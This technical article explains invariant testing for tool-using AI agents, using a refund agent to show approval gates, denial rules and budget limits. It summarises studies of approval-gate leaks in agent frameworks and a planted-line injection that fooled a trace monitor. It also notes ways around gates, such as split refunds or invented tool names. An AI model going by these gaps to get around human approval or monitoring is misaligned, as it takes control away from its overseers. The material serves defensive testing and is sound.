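# Invariant test harnesses for AI agents

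## What an invariant test checks, and when it runs

An invariant test harness is an automated test suite for an AI agent. The agent consists of a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, and the code that runs the model. The suite checks invariants, which are rules that must hold in every run, whatever the model outputs. For example, a rule might require a person's approval before any large payment, or require a run to end once its budget is gone. Developers run the suite whenever they change the agent, and hold back the change if a run breaks a rule.

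An invariant test checks the record of what an agent did. Invariant testing is mostly ordinary software testing, but a language model answers the same request differently from one run to the next, so a test cannot simply compare the agent's output with a stored correct answer.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the application declares which tools exist and what arguments they take, the model returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, and code outside the model carries out the request. The ordinary code around the model is the runtime. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, calls this code the "harness" in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, but in software testing a harness is the software that runs the tests.

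One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The runtime sends the model its instructions, the list of tools and the history of the run so far.
2. The model proposes a tool call.
3. The runtime checks the proposal, then executes it, holds it for a person or refuses it.
4. If the runtime lets the call through, the tool acts.
5. The runtime adds the result to the history and starts again at 1.

The loop ends when the model answers without proposing another tool call, or when the runtime reaches a limit. The limit matters because, as Bolin points out, a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

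Rules can be stated in the prompt or enforced in code. Codex puts some of them in the prompt, which describes file permissions and says when to ask the user before running a command. These instructions change what the model tends to propose, but the model can still violate them. A check at step 3 is ordinary code that runs on every proposed call that passes through the runtime. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually sees those calls only after they have happened. Actions that need a gate should therefore be handled by tools that the application executes itself.

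### An agent that pays refunds

Suppose a shop's support agent has three tools. `lookup_order` reads an order. `issue_refund` pays money back, but a person must first approve any refund above $100. `delete_customer` exists in the shop's system, but the rules forbid the agent from ever using it. Each run may spend up to $0.50 on model calls and take up to 20 steps, where a step is one model call plus the tool calls it produces.

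A customer reports that a $140 kettle arrived broken. The runtime keeps an ordered record of the run, its trace, which could look like this:

```
 1  model     cost=0.010
 2  propose   c1  lookup_order(order=5512)
 3  execute   c1  lookup_order(order=5512)
 4  model     cost=0.012
 5  propose   c2  issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140)
 6  approve   c2  issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140)
 7  execute   c2  issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140)
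 8  effect    c2  issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140)
 9  model     cost=0.009
10  stop      finished
```

A `propose` line records the model's request, an `execute` line records what the runtime passed to a tool, and an `effect` line records what changed outside the agent, which in this run is money leaving the shop's account. The labels c1 and c2 identify each request from proposal to effect. The run took three steps and cost $0.031.

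Published definitions of a trace tend to include less information. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run, and *Soteria* (2026) uses nearly the same format. That is enough to check rules about the order of tool calls, but not rules about refunds, because a supervisor's approval need not be a tool call, and a call to the payment tool does not prove that money moved.

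### The four invariants

In words, the refund agent has to satisfy these rules:

- Every refund effect above $100 comes after an approval of that same refund, and one approval pays out at most once.
- Every call that the runtime executes fits the schema of its tool, that is, the declared fields, types and limits.
- A denied action has no effect, whether a person rejected it or a fixed rule forbids it.
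- No run goes over $0.50 or 20 steps, and every run ends with a recorded stop.

As conditions on a trace with events e[1] to e[n]:

```
Approval  if e[i] = effect(c, issue_refund, order, amount) and amount > 100
          then some j < i has e[j] = approve(c, issue_refund, order, amount)
          and no k < i has e[k] = effect(c, ...)

Schema    if e[i] = execute(c, tool, args)
          then args fits schema(tool)

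Denial    no e[i] is effect(c, delete_customer, ...)
          if some e[j] = reject(c, ...) then no e[i] = effect(c, ...)

Budget    the costs of all model events add up to 0.50 or less
          there are at most 20 model events
          e[n] is a stop, and no earlier event is
```

The first condition requires the approval to match the refund in request, order and amount. If it required only "an approval earlier in the run", it would hold even when a supervisor approved $140 for order 5512 and the agent then refunded $900 on another order. The clause about k covers the case where the payment call times out, the runtime retries and the shop pays twice on one approval. The schema condition applies only to `execute` events, because a malformed proposal that the runtime sends back to the model has done no harm.

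Rules that require one event to come before another about the same thing appear throughout the literature. *Soteria* gives the rule that an agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) writes a family of such rules in temporal logic, a logic with operators for "always" and "at some earlier point". The simplest requires an approval before every destructive action. The paper also proposes a stricter version, in which an approval covers one exact payee and amount.

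A program can check a rule of this kind call by call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) argues that if a trace complied before the latest call, and the runtime allows only calls that keep it compliant, then it still complies afterwards. Elkoussy and Perez note an exception for rules that require something to happen eventually. A program can't tell that such a rule has failed until the run ends. Only one of the refund agent's conditions, the final stop, is of this type. The others break at one identifiable event, which a failing test can report.

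Even if the runtime can enforce all this, the tests are useful because the enforcement is code and settings, and a change can break it without anyone noticing.

The tests also cannot make up for a badly chosen rule. If the model splits the kettle refund into two payments of $70, every condition above still holds. A shop that wants to prevent this would have to add a condition on the total refunded per order.

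### What the trace has to contain

Kekatos and colleagues were limited by sparse traces when they applied their rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent under attack, their general rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which the attack succeeded, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The main cause was that none of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval event, so the rule "a payment needs an earlier approval" would flag every payment. On a second benchmark, τ-bench, whose tasks require the agent to ask before it changes anything, they found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, but this appeared only in the text of the conversation, and none of the benchmark's 26 tools was an approval tool.

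Reading approvals out of the conversation would also be risky. In one experiment, the check trusted any payee who had appeared earlier as a contact or account entry. A single planted line in the right format then changed the verdict from "flag" to "fine" in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. When the check accepted only entries returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the attack stopped working and detection did not suffer. This was shown only for the attack tested. For the refund agent, the `approve` event therefore has to come from the approval system, because a customer can type that a supervisor has already agreed.

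Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields per event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, and the state before and after. All of these are available when the tool runs, so recording them adds little overhead.

### Invariants and quality scores

A quality score measures the agent's overall performance, such as the share of complaints it resolves. The shop may well accept a drop from 91 to 90 after a prompt change if the new prompt is cheaper to run. But a single unapproved refund is a failure, no matter how many other runs go well.

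Averaging can hide a violation. Elkoussy and Perez define a compliance score as one minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. Each rule is still either true or false, but the score is graded because they also use it as a training reward, where partial credit is useful. It would be a poor choice as a gate for releases. If the refund agent's four invariants have equal weight and the agent pays out without approval in one run out of a hundred, that run scores 0.75, the other 99 score 1, and the average is 0.9975.

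A tolerance for occasional misses has the same effect. In a July 2026 guide, the software company Red Hat recommends sending the same query to the live agent eight times and requiring the right choice of tool in, for example, 85% of the runs, so seven out of eight passes. This seems sensible for choosing a search tool, but under the approval rule it would pass an agent that pays an unapproved refund in one run out of eight.

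*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies the two standards separately. Its build script requires that at least 95% of 55 synthetic cases come out as expected and that none of 12 critical faults is missed. The first threshold allows two wrong verdicts, and the second covers only the faults that Gupta classified as critical.

One trace that breaks the approval rule is enough to prove a fault, because the rule belongs to the runtime and is supposed to hold for any choice the model makes. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), an article on Google's developer blog, advises against blocking a release over a single bad run, because single runs are noisy, and recommends tracking pass rates over batches instead. That is reasonable advice about choices the model makes, such as whether it asks a clarifying question when a request is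 vague, but the approval rule doesn't depend on those choices. One clean run with a live model, however, proves very little about whether the rule holds, and how many runs are needed is a statistical question.

### Why exact matching fails

The simplest kind of software test compares a program's output with a stored correct answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how poorly this suits agents. Six models each did 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference had to come from the model. The final texts matched exactly in under 5% of comparisons. The order of tool calls was much more consistent, with a mean similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences, and the arguments scored 0.69. The preprint has a single independent author and its models date from 2024 and 2025,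 but Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found much the same with some newer models. Over 8,000 runs, the agents produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs on the same question, depending on the model.

Both studies ran the models at a temperature above zero, a setting that leaves some randomness in their choice of words. Runs can still differ at temperature zero. In theory, the model then always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), but according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change one token, and every later token depends on it. *Chronicle* (2026) adds causes outside the model: tools read data that has changed since the last run, and retries change how often a step runs.

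Yagubyan recommends testing an agent's tool calls rather than its prose, as do Mullen and Gunderman. This helps a great deal, but a test that requires one stored sequence of calls is still an exact-match test. In one of Gupta's cases, an agent that should fetch a product record directly runs a search first, then fetches the record and gives the correct answer. A strict comparison rejects the run, while a looser one that requires only that the necessary calls occur in order would accept it. The workflow's owner has to decide whether the extra search matters, and in this case the contract forbids it.

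A condition on a trace avoids most of the trouble because it mentions only the events that the rule concerns. The refund agent can look the order up twice, ask for a photo of the kettle first, or apologise in any words without affecting the approval condition. The condition still includes the arguments that matter. Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure on those tasks, but the amount of a refund is an argument, and the difference between 100 and 1,000 matters here.

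Trace conditions also catch differences that comparing answers would miss. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of a code assistant that end in the same answer, although one run searched and read the files and the other relied on the model's memory without looking anything up. Similarly, the message "your refund is on its way" reads the same whether or not the refund was approved.

Testing software against a stated property instead of an expected output is an old idea. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) traces it to QuickCheck, a tool that Claessen and Hughes published in 2000. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, and the tool generates random inputs to look for a counterexample. Hypothesis later brought the method to Python, including tests of systems that change state from one operation to the next, which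 is close to what an agent does. With an agent, the model itself supplies much of the unpredictable input, because its next proposal to the runtime can't be known in advance.

### Which changes start the suite

The other root is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change to check that what used to work still does. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, applies this to agents and calls for new tests after any change to the prompt, the tools, the model or the stored documents that the agent consults. Changes to routing rules, limits and the runtime's own libraries also call for tests, because they too can break something that used to work. Each kind of change could harm the refund agent in a different way.

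| Change | What could go wrong in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A new line about resolving complaints quickly leads the model to propose more and larger refunds, so weaknesses in the gate that never mattered begin to matter. |
| Model version | The new model writes the amount as text, "140", where the schema wants a number, and the comparison with 100 misfires. |
| Tool or its schema | A developer renames `issue_refund`, and the approval rule still looks for the old name. |
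| Routing rule | Simple complaints now go to a cheaper model, along a path that skips the approval check. |
| Limit | Someone raises the step limit for a test and forgets to put it back. |
| Runtime library | An upgrade retries timed-out calls automatically, and the shop pays twice. |

The rename is perhaps the most instructive of these, because the developer did not change the approval rule and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines may see nothing wrong.

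An agent can change without any edit by its developers. Red Hat warns that a model update can alter which tools an agent picks, with no code change to review. Bolin writes that Codex can take tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, and that such a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. Codex's sandbox does not cover these tools, which have to enforce their own limits. A suite that runs only when a developer submits code would miss both kinds of change, so part of it also has to run on a schedule.

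Each result also needs a record of what was tested. Gupta recommends storing the agent's code version, the prompt and model settings, the tool schema and the policy version with every trace. Without these details, it may be unclear whether a pass from last week applies to the current agent.

### Three ways to run a test

A scripted model returns fixed replies in place of the real model, so the test is fast, repeatable and free of model charges. Red Hat correctly objects that such a test covers only the code around the model and none of the model's decisions, but most invariants are about that code.

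A test that uses a recorded trace, the stored record of an earlier run, either checks the trace against the conditions or replays it through the agent's code. A full replay in *Chronicle* makes no model calls. Gupta cautions that rechecking old traces can't show whether a changed agent meets the conditions, which requires capturing new traces from that agent.

In a live run, the real model receives the request, and its output determines what the agent does. This is the only one of the three that shows how a new prompt or model version changes the agent's behaviour, but it costs money and its results vary from run to run.

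A live run can also pass without testing the runtime's checks. The approval condition holds in any run with no refund, and the ban on `delete_customer` holds in any run where the model never proposes it, which may be nearly all of them. A scripted model can propose the deletion on its first turn, so the test shows whether the runtime refuses it.

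## Approval gates: tests of six agent frameworks

The refund agent's approval rule needs a runtime that can hold a payment until a supervisor answers. A team can build this runtime or use an agent framework, a library that provides one with functions for pausing, resuming and cancelling a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six open-source frameworks. Five can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, another action scheduled alongside the pause went ahead while the person was still deciding.

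The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Khan, who also offers a tool meant to fix the problem. Khan has put the test code and logs online, so others can repeat the measurements.

### Four conditions

Khan holds each framework to four conditions:

- Pause: no gated effect executes between the pause and the person's decision.
- Rejection: a rejected effect never executes.
- Resume: each effect executes at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
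- Stop: once the caller learns of a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of that run lands.

An effect executes at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take it back. For an email, this is when the tool hands it over for delivery, and for a payment, it is when the tool sends the request that captures the money. While waiting for a supervisor's answer, a tool may therefore prepare a payment, as long as it doesn't send the capture request. This applies however long the wait is, since a supervisor may need several minutes to answer.

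The refund agent's rule allows at most one payout per approval. The resume condition is broader because it also covers effects that need no approval. The stop condition applies whether a person, a deadline or a spending limit ends the run.

None of the four invariants requires a held action to get a decision. A runtime that refused every action would satisfy all four, so a test suite also needs runs in which a person approves the payment and it goes out.

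### How the probes work

Each of Khan's probes is the smallest workflow that can break one condition. Its steps are plain functions, with no model or random input. The tool's only effect is to write one log entry at the commit point, so the log shows when the effect happened and how many times. Khan defined failure before running each probe, so each result is yes or no.

The pause probe runs two steps in parallel, one that asks for approval and one that has an effect. The framework fails if the effect appears in the log while the run is still waiting for an answer. The probe then rejects the request, and the framework fails the rejection condition if the effect has already happened.

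In the resume probe, a step produces an effect and then asks for approval. The framework fails if the log contains two entries for that effect after the approval. The cancellation probe cancels a run while a slow tool is running on a separate thread, and the framework fails if the effect occurs after the caller has been notified of the cancellation. The timeout probe runs the same test with a deadline instead of a cancellation.

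In OpenAI's Agents SDK, each step is a model turn, so Khan used a scripted model. Every verdict was the same in at least three separate environments. Probes like these can prove that a failure is possible but can't show how often it happens in practice, which Khan measured separately.

### Actions beside the gate

LangGraph, a widely used framework from LangChain, shows most clearly how the pause fails. A LangGraph workflow is a graph of steps that run in rounds, and each round executes all the steps that are ready. If one step pauses for approval, LangGraph waits for the other steps in that round to finish before it stops scheduling and returns control to the program that can pass on the supervisor's answer. By then the other steps' actions have already taken effect, so a faster supervisor could not prevent them.

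Khan tested this with pauses of zero to two seconds, running each length 20 times, and the effect occurred during the pause every time. In another demonstration, the neighbouring step sent a real web request to a local server. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

To rule out that the failure came from the way the probes were written, Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each was a tree of three to eight steps, with one approval gate in a random place and one to three steps with effects. The position of an effect relative to the gate fully determined the outcome:

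| Position of the effect | Executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| Beside the gate, in the same round | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The last row shows that the gate worked for the actions placed behind it. The random workflows covered only LangGraph, and none had branches that rejoined.

### Results by framework

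The six frameworks include LangGraph twice, in Python and in JavaScript, so the five that fail the pause probe represent four independent designs. A dash in the table means the probe did not apply or Khan did not run it.

| Failure | LangGraph | LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect beside the gate lands during the pause | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no such gate |
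| Rejection comes too late | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no such gate |
| Effect repeats after resuming | yes | yes | no | no | no | – |
| Effect lands after cancellation, tool on a worker thread | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect lands after cancellation, asynchronous tool | no | yes | – | no | no | – |
| Effect lands after a reported timeout | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no, but see below |

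CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no gate that could leak. The leaks in the first row cause the late rejections in the second, which are therefore not a separate fault.

The frameworks that passed the resume probe keep a record of finished work. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks store completed results in the paused run's saved state, and LlamaIndex restores each step's progress. LangGraph instead reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, in both languages, so any effect the step had before requesting approval happens twice.

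Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool runs. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function wherever it waits for something, and asynchronous tools stopped cleanly. Python can't interrupt ordinary code on a separate thread, and tools that ran this way still took effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools failed to stop, because the language can't interrupt a promise, its standard form of asynchronous work. A developer who rewrites an asynchronous Python tool as ordinary threaded code could therefore break cancellation without changing any code that handles it.

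The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's SDK raises an error before the agent runs if the developer sets the SDK's own time limit on a tool it could not interrupt. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the late tool has finished and its action has taken effect. It passes because no effect follows the report, but the caller waits past the deadline and the action still happens. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan set the deadline from outside. LlamaIndex passed, although one of the public bug reports that Khan collected describes a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

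Khan ranks the leak beside the gate as the most serious failure because it defeats the purpose of asking for approval. The harm from a repeated effect depends on the tool. Setting an order's status to "refunded" a second time changes nothing, but sending a payment a second time costs more money.

Khan ran the same probes on Temporal, a well-known durable-execution engine, which records every completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Effects no longer repeated after resuming, because Temporal returns the recorded result of a finished step. But the neighbouring action still went ahead during the pause, and effects still occurred after timeouts and after the cancellation of tools that don't regularly report back to the engine. Temporal's documentation describes the behaviour on cancellation and timeout, and it doesn't guarantee that one branch waits for another.

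These results are for specific versions, such as LangGraph 1.2.7 and version 0.17.7 of OpenAI's SDK. A later release may fix a failure or introduce one.

### How often the failure occurs

The leak can occur only when the model proposes a consequential action and at least one other call in the same turn. Khan wrote ten tasks, gave each model a consequential tool and two read-only tools per task, and ran every task 100 times. GPT-4o proposed such a combination in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o did it in 75% of the runs on a cleanup task and never on a transfer task, while Claude did it in 34% of the transfer runs and never on the cleanup task.

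Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama seemed almost perfectly safe at first, producing the risky plan in 0.3% of runs or less. Khan had accessed all the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, and so ran a control without the consequential tool, leaving only harmless reads. GPT-4o combined the two reads in 12 of 15 trials. The other three models never combined them in 90 trials, so caution could not explain their low rates. When accessed directly through a provider, Llama 3.3 produced the risky plan in 8% of usable runs overall and 90% of those on the cleanup task. A newer Gemini model reached 2% on Google's own service, and a newer DeepSeek model stayed at zero. A test suite's configuration record therefore needs to include the route to the model as well as its name.

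Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and let the simulated actions execute. This experiment used only three tasks, chosen because they tend to produce the risky plan.

| Model | Runs in which the action executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

In every run where a model produced the plan, the action executed during the pause. As Khan acknowledges, this result adds little to the probe results, because the scheduler makes execution almost inevitable once the plan exists. How often models produce the plan is uncertain, and the total of 215 is specific to these three tasks. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex, with 121 leaks in 300 runs, and on LangGraph.js, with 143.

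By contrast, in ordinary work on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude usually made changes one at a time, though they often read several things at once. Of their 431 turns with tool calls, 71 contained a change, and none of those also contained a harmless read. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with changes, and Claude never did.

The habit seems to depend on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, it proposed both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Jobs with several actions are fairly common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes. These figures don't measure how often the failure happens in deployed agents, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, they support the conclusion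 that a team can't rely on the model to propose its actions in separate turns.

### Defect or documented design

A maintainer could answer that the frameworks work as documented, which is largely right for repeated effects, at least in LangGraph. According to LangChain, a resumed step restarts from its beginning, "so any code before the interrupt runs again". A developer who puts a payment before the approval request has missed this in the documentation, but the shop still pays twice, and a test would catch the mistake.

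The documentation is less clear about neighbouring actions. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes the function as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", which sounds like the whole graph. OpenAI writes in its guide to approvals that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it", and its *Human-in-the-loop* guide for the JavaScript version of the SDK also describes the run as pausing. Khan concludes that a reasonable developer would expect everything to wait, and found no framework documentation warning that neighbouring effects proceed. An older LangChain page explains that steps running in parallel can each ask for approval, so that several requests are open at once. This implies that one request does not stop the step next to it, but a developer would have to work that out.

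The maintainers' position is known mainly through Khan's account of the public bug trackers. A LangGraph maintainer opened an issue about steps with several approval requests, and it was still open in July 2026, labelled as an enhancement. Developers had merged a partial fix, and three related bugs were closed together in January. The issue concerns a step with two open requests that runs again after one answer, not an effect on a neighbouring branch, so it only weakly supports Khan's inference that the maintainers also want a full pause. Of the 13 public reports that Khan counts as direct evidence, six concern repeated effects, five concern the handling of parallel requests, and two concern cancellation. None describes an action that executed while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

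A more serious problem with calling the leak a broken approval gate is that every action behind the gate in the random workflows waited, 363 times out of 363. The actions that leaked had no gate of their own. The live experiment also put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. Khan's example is an operator who requires approval before a refund and expects the refund to wait. The results show that a pause elsewhere in the run would not protect a $140 refund, but they don't show that the refund would go out unapproved if `issue_refund` itself required approval.

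This can still do harm. Some teams make approval a separate step in the workflow, and if a later edit makes the payment run in parallel with that step instead of after it, the payment no longer waits for approval. One action can also depend on another. For example, an agent might propose closing an account and, in the same turn, emailing the customer that the account is closed. If only the closure needs approval, the email goes out during the pause, and the customer has a false message if the closure is rejected.

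Sometimes the leak is exactly what the owner wants. If the refund agent proposes refunds of $60 and $140 in one turn, only the larger one needs approval, and the shop may be happy to pay the smaller one immediately. The refund agent's approval condition allows this, because it ties each approval to one request. A shop that wants the whole run to wait needs an additional condition:

```
Full pause  if e[i] is an effect, then every request held before i
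            has an approve or reject event before i
```

A suite with this condition would fail on any of the five frameworks that have a gate as soon as a scripted model proposed both refunds together. The team could then change the workflow or decide that it doesn't need a full pause.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework with parallel steps has three options. It can make every action in a round wait for the approval, which gives up some of the parallelism. It can let the other actions in the round run without waiting. Or it can require a separate component to authorize each action immediately before its commit point. A framework could include this component, but Khan puts it in a separate process, called SoundGate, so that it works with any framework and doesn't change when the framework does.

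A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, sends SoundGate the identity of the run, a key for the action and a flag that says whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this action has already been released in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
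5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. The framework still starts neighbouring steps during the pause, but their payments now wait at the gate, while harmless reads bypass it and run as before. Rule 1 stops a late payment from a thread that survives a cancellation, and rule 2 stops a second payment if LangGraph repeats a step after resuming. Rule 2 detects duplicates only within one run, so a customer who starts a new conversation could still get a second refund for the same kettle unless the payment system checks for that.

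With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench retail episodes with automatic approval to see whether the gate blocks legitimate work. All 20 changes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

These results depend on every effect passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool runs without approval, and the gate's log contains no sign of it. Khan considers finding all such tools in a real codebase the main burden of the approach. Llama invented tool names in 117 of 1,000 runs, which exposed a less obvious way around the gate. If a runtime sends unknown names to a general-purpose handler, that handler also needs a wrapper or has to refuse them.

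The operating system can enforce part of the condition. Khan ran the tools in an environment where the gate was the only reachable network address, so a tool without a wrapper failed with an error the first time it tried to reach anything else. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, which Khan also tried. A team that doesn't want these restrictions in production could still use them in its tests, where a forgotten wrapper would make the run fail.

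A single path to all effects also appears in industry. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a gateway on a business software platform that checks every tool call for its schema, permissions, scope, risk and duplicates before executing it. A risky call waits for human review, and the waiting state survives a restart. Pan and Hou call bypassing the gateway "architecturally impossible", though this is their assessment of their own system. They report a 0.5% rate of errors from risky actions that ran without review. Sending every call through the gateway evidently doesn't ensure that the right ones are held, and that error rate would violate an invariant.

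An external gate also needs tests. In randomised tests of SoundGate, a held action was released at once if it was submitted again with the approval flag off, and it could be released a second time when the approval arrived. A later check of all possible orderings in a small model of the gate showed that a late rejection could mark an already released action as rejected. Khan fixed both faults and kept a regression test for each.

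### Assertions for a test suite

A team can test most of these failures with a scripted model and a fake payment service. For the refund agent, it could start with the following cases.

| Situation | Assertion |
|---|---|
| The model proposes refunds of $140 and $250 in one turn, and the supervisor approves only the first | No payment happens before the approval, and afterwards only the $140 goes out |
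| The supervisor rejects a refund, and the runtime resumes or retries | The refund is never paid |
| A $60 refund, which needs no approval, comes before an approval request in the same step | The $60 is paid once, even after the run resumes |
| The process restarts while a request is open, and the supervisor then approves | The refund is paid once |
| Someone cancels the run while the payment tool is still preparing the payment | No payment follows the cancellation |
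| The supervisor approves after the cancellation | No payment follows |
| The same approval arrives twice | The refund is paid once |
| The runtime submits a held refund again with the approval flag off | The refund stays on hold |
| The model calls a tool that doesn't exist | The runtime refuses and nothing changes |

An approval can arrive after a cancellation in practice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which collects design decisions for agent runtimes with tests for each, describes a late click on "Allow" that still ran the step because the request had stayed on the screen. It recommends stopping a run in every phase, including during a retry and while an approval request is open, and checking each time that no new tool or model request starts.

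The fake payment service should write the log, because the runtime may report that it has stopped everything when it hasn't. The log also has to stay open after the run reports its end. The refund agent's conditions forbid any event after the final stop, but a test that closes the log then will miss a late payment. Waiting a fixed time makes tests slow and unreliable, so it is better for the fake tool to block just before its commit point until the test releases it. The test cancels the run, releases the tool, waits for it to finish and then reads the log.

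Failures that depend on timing may not appear on the first run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests doing thirty repeats of the tests with an open approval request, and ordering events by sequence number instead of clock time. One of its own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and the cause was never found.

The most important assertion is the approval condition's demand that the shop pays exactly the refund that the supervisor approved. Repeated steps make this harder than it sounds. If a LangGraph step asks the model for an amount and then requests approval, resuming the step asks the model again, and the second answer may differ. The supervisor has seen $140, but the code that follows the approval may now hold $900. A scripted model can produce this situation on purpose:

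```
model = script( issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140),
                issue_refund(order=5512, amount=900) )

run = start(agent, model)
assert run.waiting_for == issue_refund(order=5512, amount=140)
assert payments == []

run.approve()
assert payments == [] or payments == [refund(order=5512, amount=140)]
```

If the amount changes from $140 to $900 after approval, the runtime passes the test by paying the approved $140 or by detecting the change and requesting approval again. It fails if it pays $900. A second test, in which the amount stays the same, must end with exactly one payment. Without it, a runtime that never pays would pass.

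An external gate doesn't solve this automatically. SoundGate identifies each action by a key, and Khan suggests several ways to choose one. A key such as `refund:5512` stays the same when a step repeats, but it leaves out the amount, so an approval under that key would also release a refund of $900. A key computed from all the arguments changes with the amount, so an altered refund needs its own approval. The arguments must first be put into a standard form so that 140 and 140.0 give the same key. Identifiers assigned by the framework are the riskiest choice for catching duplicates, because if the framework assigns a new one each time it repeats a step, the second payment looks like a new action.

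## Denials: paired approve and reject runs, and rules that always forbid

A denial can come from a person or from a fixed rule. The shop's supervisor may reject a particular refund, while the ban on `delete_customer` applies in every run. Khan's probes checked for actions that ran before the supervisor had answered. A test can also check whether the supervisor's answer, once given, determines what happens next.

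A test suite made up only of rejections would give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured two trivial agents on 100 cases from a simulated shop. The agent that never acted prevented all 100 denied effects but completed none of the 100 approved actions, and the agent that always acted had the opposite results.

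### Two duties

Deng and colleagues therefore set two requirements for an agent. Refusal safety requires that no denied effect occur after the decision, even one the agent later undoes. Bounded authorization completeness requires the agent to finish every approved action within a fixed number of turns, as long as the action is still possible, the approval still stands and any conditions on it still hold.

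Their decisions contain more than a yes or a no. Each one has a version number, a set of authorized actions, a set of denied effects and a set of conditions. At any moment, the work that the agent still owes is:

```
pending = actions authorized by the latest decision
          minus actions already done
```

Suppose the supervisor approves a refund of $140 and rejects one of $250. The $140 refund stays in the pending set until the shop has paid it. If the supervisor withdraws the approval before then, a new version replaces the old one and the $140 refund leaves the set. The $250 refund stays denied until someone decides otherwise.

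The refund agent's denial condition is narrower than this for rejections, because it forbids only effects that carry the rejected request's label. After a rejection, the model could propose the same refund under a new label, or split it into two payments of $70 that need no approval. A condition on the effect covers both routes, and a further condition covers the second duty:

```
Denial      if e[i] = reject(c, issue_refund, order, amount)
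by effect   then no later event is a refund effect on that order,
            unless a new approval of that refund comes first

Completion  if e[i] = approve(c, issue_refund, order, amount)
            and nobody withdraws the approval
            then some j > i has e[j] = effect(c, issue_refund, order, amount)
```

The new denial condition would also forbid a partial refund of $60 after a rejected refund of $140, so the shop has to decide how much a rejection covers. A program can judge the completion condition only at the end of a run. This condition can also conflict with the budget rule, since a run that runs out of budget may leave an approved refund unpaid. A completion test should therefore give the run enough budget to finish.

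### Paired runs

To test both duties together, Deng and colleagues run each case twice from the same starting state and change only the decision. With a scripted model and a fake payment service, a pair for the refund agent might look like this:

```
def payments_after(decision):
    shop = copy(snapshot)            # order 5512, nothing refunded yet
    run = start(agent, scripted_model, shop)
    run.answer(decision)
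    run.finish()
    return shop.payment_log

assert payments_after("reject")  == []
assert payments_after("approve") == [refund(order=5512, amount=140)]
```

Since everything else is equal, any difference between the runs comes from the decision. There are four possible outcomes.

| After approval | After rejection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | No effect | The decision controls the action |
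| No effect | No effect | The action never happens, so the rejection proves nothing |
| Effect | Effect | The action ignores the decision |
| No effect | Effect | The agent treats a yes as a no and the reverse |

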